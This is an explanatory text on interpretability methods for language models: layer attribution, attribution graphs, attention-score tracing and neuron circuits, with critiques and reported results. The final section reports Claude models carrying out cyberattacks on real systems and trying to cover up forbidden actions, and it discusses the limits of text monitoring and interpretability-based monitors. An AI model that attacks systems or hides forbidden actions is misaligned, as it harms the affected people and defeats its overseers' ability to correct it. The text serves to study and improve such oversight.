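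The measured effect of a route also depends on the replacement input, much as an attribution depends on its baseline. When GPT-2 small completes a range such as "estimates that 40-", it writes a number 88.1% of the time. Adding random noise to the input of one attention head lowered this to 82.5%, but giving the same head a different number lowered it only to 88.0%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suspect that the head helps to recognise that the preceding token is a number, regardless of its value. If so, only the noise disrupts what the head detects, and an investigator who tried only other numbers would conclude that this route hardly matters.

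### Layer shares that always add up

Path patching requires a separate experiment for each hypothesis, so a method that divides a prediction among the layers in one pass is attractive. Duc Anh Nguyen (2026), in *IG-Lens*, proposes one whose shares add up exactly to the change in a word's probability. It takes the hidden vector $h_L$ that the model holds at one position after layer $L$. It then applies the model's final normalisation, unembedding and softmax directly to that vector, as if there were no further layers. This gives a probability $f(h_L)$ for the chosen word. The share of a layer is the integral of the gradient of $f$ along the straight line from the previous chosen layer's vector to its own. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, that integral is just

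$$\phi_{L_j} = f(h_{L_j}) - f(h_{L_{j-1}}).$$

The shares add up to the final probability minus the probability for a baseline vector, because the intermediate terms cancel. The default program therefore computes no gradients and has no integration error.

The shares add up exactly for any list of numbers, because successive differences always sum to the last number minus the first. We could replace $f$ in the middle layers with an unrelated function, and the shares would still have the correct total. So a correct total is not evidence that $f$ measures anything relevant to those layers.

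The shares also depend on which layers the investigator includes. In Nguyen's example, Llama 3.2 1B answers a question about the capital of Vietnam. For the second half of "Hanoi", the shares of layers 12 to 16 were 0.025, 0.015, 0.180, 0.190 and 0.59. With only layers 12 and 16 included, layer 16 would have received 0.975. Nguyen acknowledges this dependence and interprets each share as the added probability that becomes readable after the previous chosen layer.

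A word may become readable long after the network has computed it. Suppose a hidden vector has two coordinates and the final readout uses only the first. Layer 1 computes the answer and stores it in the second coordinate, and layer 2 copies it to the first. IG-Lens credits only layer 2, although blocking layer 1 would remove the answer. A similar delay can occur when a model computes a fact at one position in the text and a later attention head copies it to the position of the answer. The readout omits whatever a layer contributes through later attention and MLP blocks, which Nguyen describes as the trade-off for an exact sum.

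Conductance instead treats each layer as a cross-section that the whole contribution passes through. The shares of the units in each layer therefore add up to the full change, and adding the layers together would count that change once per layer. In the example with two coordinates, conductance would assign the full change to the second coordinate after layer 1 and to the first coordinate after layer 2, which correctly describes the route.

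IG-Lens is better suited to finding the layer by which a prediction has become readable. Experiments are needed to tell whether the model also computes the prediction mainly in that layer. Nguyen proposes switching off that layer and checking whether this lowers the prediction's probability more than switching off other layers does, but has not reported results.

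## How pathway tracing works in language models

When a language model completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", input attribution divides the score of "Austin" among the words of the prompt. "Dallas" and "capital" would probably get large shares. But they could get the same shares whether the model first works out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalls the capital of Texas, or has memorised "Austin" as the answer to questions that mention Dallas and a capital. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) identifies an internal step at which Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, represents "Texas", and shows that this step can be manipulated.

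Researchers can trace pathways in a language model with an attribution graph, a weighted graph for one prompt that links the input tokens, the model's internal features and the output logits. Building the graph involves several approximations, so researchers then have to test it on the model itself.

### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, start with the MLP layers. A single MLP neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes a graph of neurons hard to read. They therefore train a substitute for the MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. It consists of a very large number of features, of which only a few are active at a time. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations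 $a^\ell$ and the reconstructed MLP output $\hat{y}^\ell$ are

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^\ell\big), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, a^k.$$

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and returns 0 otherwise. Training reduces the squared difference between the reconstructed and real MLP outputs, and a penalty on active features keeps most features at 0. People can often tell what a feature responds to by reading the texts that activate it. For example, one feature might respond to the word "digital", and another might raise the score of a particular next word.

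The substitute is imperfect. For an 18-layer research model, the largest transcoder had 10 million features, about 88 of them active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Haiku, with 30 million features and about 235 active per token, the error was 21.7%. When Ameisen and colleagues ran the 18-layer model with features in place of its MLPs, it made the same top prediction as the original on only half of their test prompts. (They had left out prompts on which the original model was wrong or very confident.)

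For each prompt, researchers build a corrected replacement model. They add back the difference between each real MLP output and its reconstruction as a constant, called an error node. They also freeze the attention weights and the normalisation divisors. The corrected model reproduces every logit on that prompt, but it would do so no matter how poor the features were.

The feature thresholds are now the only nonlinear steps, so the direct influence of a source $s$ on a target $t$ is a simple product:

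$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}.$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source. The weight $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the routes from $s$ to $t$ through skip connections and frozen attention heads. Routes that pass through other features are represented by separate edges. The edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the graph does not show where the errors come from.

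A miniature graph for the Dallas prompt, with invented numbers, shows how to read the edges. Each row lists what one node receives:

| Target | From "Dallas" | From "capital" | From the Texas feature | From a "say a capital" feature | From an error node | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas feature | 3 | 0 | – | – | 1 | 4 |
| "Say a capital" feature | 0 | 3 | – | – | 0 | 3 |
| Logit of "Austin" | 2 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 10 |

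The Texas feature contributes 5 units to the logit, and three quarters of its input came from "Dallas", so the path from "Dallas" through Texas contributes 3.75 units. Adding the direct edge of 2 gives "Dallas" a total of 5.75. "Capital" contributes 3, and the remaining 1.25 units come from the error node. A list of word shares would contain only the 5.75 and the 3, while the graph also shows that most of the contribution from "Dallas" passed through a representation of Texas.

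Real graphs can have millions of edges even for short prompts, so Ameisen and colleagues prune them. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node to sum to 1. To find a node's influence, they multiply the edges along each route from it to the output and add up the products. CAGE applies the same matrix sum to generated sentences. In the miniature graph, the Texas feature has an influence of 50% and "Dallas" has 57.5%. Influences can add up to more than 100% because several nodes can lie on one route. By default, pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the total influence, then the edges that account for about 98% of what is left. This usually reduces the number of nodes about tenfold and edges about 500-fold. Researchers then group similar features by hand and label the groups.

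As in CAGE, influence is not an amount of the target score. In the earlier network $y = 2h_1 - h_2$ at $x = 3$, the edges into the output have values 6 and −3. Pruning rescales these to 2/3 and 1/3, which hides the fact that they partly cancel.

### Where the graph is exact

In the corrected replacement model, the edges are exact in all three senses. The edges into a target add up to its input, a backward pass computes them without approximation, and deleting a source lowers the target's input by exactly that edge's value if the other sources keep their values.

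The contribution traced from an input may not match the effect of removing it when a feature along the way has a threshold. Suppose the Texas feature has a threshold of 2. Deleting "Dallas" reduces the feature's input from 4 to 1, which switches it off. The logit then loses the 5 units that came through Texas and the 2 that came directly from "Dallas", 7 in total, although the routes from "Dallas" carried only 5.75.

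Error nodes leave part of the computation unexplained. In one of the better graphs for the 18-layer model, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the words of the prompt, and the rest started at error nodes. With a separate transcoder for each layer, 37% traced back to the words of the same prompt. In another case, Haiku refused a request for malware that Ameisen and colleagues had written in scrambled capitals and misspellings. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal.

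Pruning loses further detail. Ameisen and colleagues score a graph by the share of input to its important nodes that comes from non-error nodes, counting pruned nodes as errors. For one prompt that asks the model to complete an acronym, the score fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with the default 55.

The standard graph also contains only active features, so it leaves out features that may matter because something has switched them off. In Haiku, for example, the names of well-known people suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why the model invents an answer, an investigator needs to know why those features were inactive.

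A more basic problem is that the replacement model may reach the right output by different steps from the original. For a prompt that pairs Copenhagen with Denmark, per-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into features in layer 1. This made the graph much easier to read, but the shorter graph misrepresents the original model if that model repeats the step across layers.

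### Testing the graph on the original model

Ameisen and colleagues test a graph by changing features inside the original model and checking whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts. For the sum 36 + 59, Haiku's graph contained separate routes for the last digit and the approximate size of the answer. When they reversed the features for the 6 in 36, the last-digit route weakened and the size route stayed mostly intact. The model then answered 98 instead of 95, as if the last digits were 9 and 9. The pattern did not fully hold when they reversed the features for the 9 in 59. The model answered 91, although adding 6 and 6 would have given a last digit of 2.

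These tests are easier to pass than they may appear. The researchers usually change whole groups of features at once and choose the range of layers where the change has the largest effect. They often set the features to the negative of their original value because setting them to 0 has too little effect. They also keep attention frozen. Under these conditions, the direct effect of one feature on the next is almost certain to match its edge, so the test is mainly useful for showing whether the change carries on through further steps.

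More systematic tests gave mixed results. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off every feature in the graph and measured the effect on later features. The effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graph predicted. They also made the same changes to both the corrected replacement and the original 18-layer model. One layer later, the two models had changed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction). But the normalised squared error was already about 0.4, and the differences grew considerably over the following layers. The graphs therefore seem reasonably good at predicting which features affect which others, but much worse at predicting the size of those effects.

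### Explaining where attention goes

Freezing the attention weights can leave out the step an investigator wants to understand. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku's graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output "Sally", but it does not show why the model attended to "Sally" rather than another word. Similarly, when Haiku picks option B in a multiple-choice question, the graph traces the answer to the letter B in the list but does not show how the model identified B as correct.

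Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill this gap by dividing up the attention score, the number that a head computes for a pair of positions before the softmax. The score is the product $x_q^\top W x_k$ of the residual streams at the query and key positions, with a matrix $W$ that belongs to the head. If a sparse autoencoder writes each stream as a sum of feature vectors $f_i$ with activations $a_i$ and $b_j$, the score becomes

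$$x_q^\top W x_k = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} a_i\, b_j\, \big(f_i^\top W f_j\big) + \text{terms for biases and errors}.$$

Each term belongs to a pair of features, one at each position. In the earlier example of a prompt with two phone numbers, such a pair might link the name in the question to information at the position of the right number. Frozen attribution assigned no credit to that name. These terms are in units of attention score, so we cannot add them to the words' shares of the output.

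On the "Sally" prompt, the heads combined a general tendency to attend to names with a more specific tendency to attend to names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues prevented a small set of heads from matching against the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts. On the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to a "correct answer" feature, and moving that feature to a different option changed Haiku's choice.

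The method also has to identify which heads carried each edge. There are too many routes through heads between distant layers to list, so Kamath and colleagues place features in the residual stream at every layer. Each edge then crosses only one layer and doesn't pass through a chain of heads, but the edges through the MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for the particular prompt. Dividing up the scores also doesn't fully explain the attention weights, because the softmax makes each position's weight depend on the scores of all the others. A position with a high score gets little attention if another position has a much higher one.

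Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the method in *Circuits Updates – November 2025* to study how a model withholds information. Haiku answered all 129 of their two-option questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when they added a sentence implying that the user would do harm with the answer. Harm-detecting features at the key positions interacted with refusal features at the query position, which lowered the attention to the correct option. Suppressing one refusal feature restored accuracy to 93%. Input attribution might have identified the added sentence as the cause, but it could not have located the refusal feature.

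### Tracing the original neurons

Trained features are expensive and leave errors, so Arora and colleagues returned to the model's own MLP neurons. They score neurons with relevance patching, or RelP, which they developed at about the same time as another group. RelP builds a frozen version of the model by holding constant the attention weights, the normalisation divisors and the ratio $\mathrm{SiLU}(z)/z$ in each gate, and it applies the half rule where the gate multiplies the other factor. If $m$ is the target score, the attribution of a neuron $v$ is

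$$\big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\, \frac{\partial m_{\text{frozen}}}{\partial v},$$

where $x'$ is a slightly different prompt, such as one with a plural subject instead of a singular one. If no such prompt is available, the baseline is an activation of 0. One backward pass scores every neuron. There are no error nodes, because the neurons are part of the model.

They tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B with four kinds of sentences that require a verb to agree with its subject. The target score was the difference between the logits of the two verb forms. From 300 pairs of sentences per task they selected the neurons with the highest average attributions, and they evaluated this circuit on 40 new pairs. Let $m(C)$ be the score when the neurons in the circuit $C$ work normally and all others have their average activations. Let $m(\varnothing)$ be the score when every neuron has its average activation,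 and $m(M)$ the score of the full model. Then

$$\text{circuit faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Circuit completeness, which is unrelated to the completeness of attributions, uses the same formula but replaces $m(C)$ with the score when only the circuit is ablated. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. For example, if the full model scores 4, the fully ablated model scores 0, and the circuit alone scores 3.8, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.95. If ablating only the circuit leaves a score of 0.2, its completeness is 0.05.

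With RelP, a circuit of about 200 neurons was enough for nearly perfect values of both, although the model has about 459,000 MLP neurons at each token position. The circuit consists only of MLP neurons, so attention heads keep working throughout the test. Arora and colleagues used the neurons' activations inside the MLP instead of the MLP's output, which earlier studies had used, and this change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They suggest that the nonlinearity, which acts on each neuron separately, encourages individual neurons to take on distinct roles.

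The other choice was RelP itself, which needed fewer neurons than integrated gradients (IG) and one backward pass instead of ten. But ten steps is few for IG on a language model, so numerical error may explain some of IG's disadvantage. The comparison also used a version of IG that varies a hidden unit's activation directly instead of moving the input along a line, so the properties proved for IG don't carry over to it. Conductance does have IG's completeness property, but Arora and colleagues note that recent benchmarks don't include conductance.

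They then traced the Dallas question in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. The program selected 257 neurons, and the researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states, as we would expect if the model uses Texas to find the capital. Multiplying a group's activations by a suitable number between −4 and 4 changed the top answer for every group except "state". On most of 50 similar questions, changing the strength of a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

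The results suggest that the Texas step is not an artefact of Anthropic's trained features, since it also appeared in a different model with a different method. However, the researchers knew which groups to look for and selected the neurons by hand.

### Input attributions for internal neurons

Hand selection is slow, and it makes people more likely to see the mechanism they expect. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the work by applying input attribution inside the model. It computes input attributions for each neuron in a circuit by treating the neuron's activation as the target score and taking gradient times input for every token of the prompt, again in the frozen model. It then computes how much the neuron contributes to each of the most likely output words. A neuron that represents Texas should have a large input attribution for "Dallas" and a positive contribution to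 "Austin". Together, the two sets of scores connect the words of the prompt to an internal step and that step to the answer.

Researchers usually label a neuron by looking at the tokens on which it is most active. ADAG's attributions show that this method can miss much of what a neuron responds to. For randomly chosen neurons in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, the eight preceding tokens explained the activation well only in the first three layers. Neurons in later layers depended on tokens farther back.

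ADAG groups neurons whose lists of input attributions and output contributions are both similar. For each pair of neurons, it computes the cosine similarity of each list, sets negative values to 0, and takes the harmonic mean of the two results. Similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.18, while their ordinary average is 0.5. Two neurons that respond to the same words but push the output in opposite directions therefore usually end up in different groups. With 16 groups on the capitals questions, 0.1% of the pairs within a group had fully opposed contributions, compared with 14.4% for *k*-means, a standard clustering method.

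A language model then writes a description of each group, and a second model tries to predict the group's attributions from that description. On eight groups from the capitals task, these predictions had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true output contributions, compared with 0.65 for predictions from human descriptions. For input attributions, the correlations were 0.77 and 0.78. Arora and colleagues also used ADAG on a prompt that gets the chat model to give harmful medical advice, and found groups of neurons they could steer to change this behaviour.

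Like other frozen attributions, ADAG's input attributions give no credit to a word that affects a neuron only by directing attention.

### How reliable the circuits are

Several methods can score the parts of a circuit, and the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark compares them on whole attention heads and MLP blocks. It measures how far circuit faithfulness is from 1, averaged over circuits of every size, so lower values are better. The tasks are identifying the person who receives something in a sentence, arithmetic, a multiple-choice question about coloured objects, and easy and hard science questions. Arora and colleagues report these results for Llama 3.1:

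| Method | Recipient | Arithmetic | Colours | Easy science | Hard science | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| The same, with IG | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Random | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Edge attribution patching multiplies the change in a component's output by the ordinary gradient, with nothing frozen. It matched RelP on average, so RelP's advantage for individual neurons did not carry over to larger components. All three methods were far better than chance.

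A circuit can pass this kind of test and still reveal little about the task. If it contains parts that the model needs for every task, ablating it will ruin performance on all of them. Li and Subramani (2026) therefore ask in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* whether a circuit is consistent (the same parts recur across examples) and specific (ablating it harms its own task more than other tasks).

The study covered six tasks, from addition to science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The researchers computed attributions with RelP and with EAP-IG, the version of edge attribution patching that uses IG. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the 10% of the model's parts with the highest attributions as the example's circuit. The parts that appeared in at least half of these circuits formed the task's circuit. The table gives the median percentage of an example's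 circuit that belonged to the task's circuit. It also gives the specificity gap, which is how much more accuracy a task lost when they ablated its own circuit than when they ablated another task's.

| Parts | Method | Recurring parts | Specificity gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
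| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks were consistent but barely specific to their tasks, since many contained the same MLP blocks. In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of those heads attended mostly to the start of the text.

Neuron circuits were far more specific, but few neurons recurred. This need not contradict the finding that 200 neurons can control subject-verb agreement. That test used sentences built from templates and selected neurons by their average attributions, which favour neurons that matter repeatedly. In Li and Subramani's study, 10% of the neurons is at least 22,000, so even 4% of one example's circuit is around a thousand neurons. A small recurring group could produce much of the effect while most of the circuit changes with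 the example. Neurons still recurred much less than the larger components at every cutoff Li and Subramani tried.

Changing the attribution method also altered the component circuit more than changing the task did. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task shared only 23% of their combined parts, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared 56%.

Trained features did not solve the problem in Li and Subramani's preliminary test on Gemma 2 2B. Circuits of sparse autoencoder features were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent. Li and Subramani did not test cross-layer transcoders, but Ameisen and colleagues report a related difficulty with them. They wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve.

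Both results suggest that it will be hard to remove a harmful behaviour by switching off its circuit. Switching off a circuit of large components will probably damage unrelated abilities. Switching off a neuron circuit traced from one harmful answer may damage them less, but many of its neurons may play no part in the next harmful answer.

### Costs and uses compared with input attribution

Tracing takes more preparation than input attribution and more work to interpret:

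| | Input attribution | Attribution graph | Neuron circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | None | Train a transcoder for the model | None |
| Computation for one prompt | One backward pass for the cheapest methods, thousands of passes for accurate IG | About one backward pass per active feature | One backward pass to score neurons, and more for edges |
| Main assumptions | The baseline, and any freezing or credit rule | Frozen attention and normalisation, and features that work like the MLPs | Frozen attention, normalisation and gates, and the half rule |
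| Result | One number per token | Features and connections that need labels | Neurons and connections that need labels |

Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder on an H100, a data-centre GPU, takes about 210 hours for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 (with 2 million features) and about 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version (with 5 million features). Once trained, the transcoder can be used for any number of prompts. A complete graph for a 20-token prompt with 88 active features per token would take roughly 1,800 backward passes, although following only the most influential features takes less time. Neuron circuits don't require training a transcoder, but a thorough circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

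Input attribution takes less work than tracing, so it is the better place to start when looking for the sentence in a document that led to a false statement. Deleting that sentence tests the result directly. Tracing is worthwhile when the answer depends on what happened between the prompt and the output. For example, it can help determine whether a model failed to represent the right answer internally or represented it but did not output it. An investigator can also combine the methods, using input attribution to find the relevant words and then tracing the routes from them.

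Anthropic, which developed attribution graphs, is no longer mainly trying to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that over the past year the team has moved towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, because a complete account has proved difficult and the need for practical tools has grown. Claude models have carried out cyberattacks on real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" and which parts of the context drove its decisions. Newer models can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitoring their text is less useful. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*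 (2025).

Some newer tools describe internal states without tracing how one state leads to the next. The concept-reading tool that Ayonrinde and Lindsey improved needs only one linear map per layer and no separate graph for each prompt. Lindsey reports that translating internal activity into text is proving easier than fully explaining the mechanisms. Anthropic already runs monitors based on these translations, but does not yet consider them reliable enough to be its main defence.
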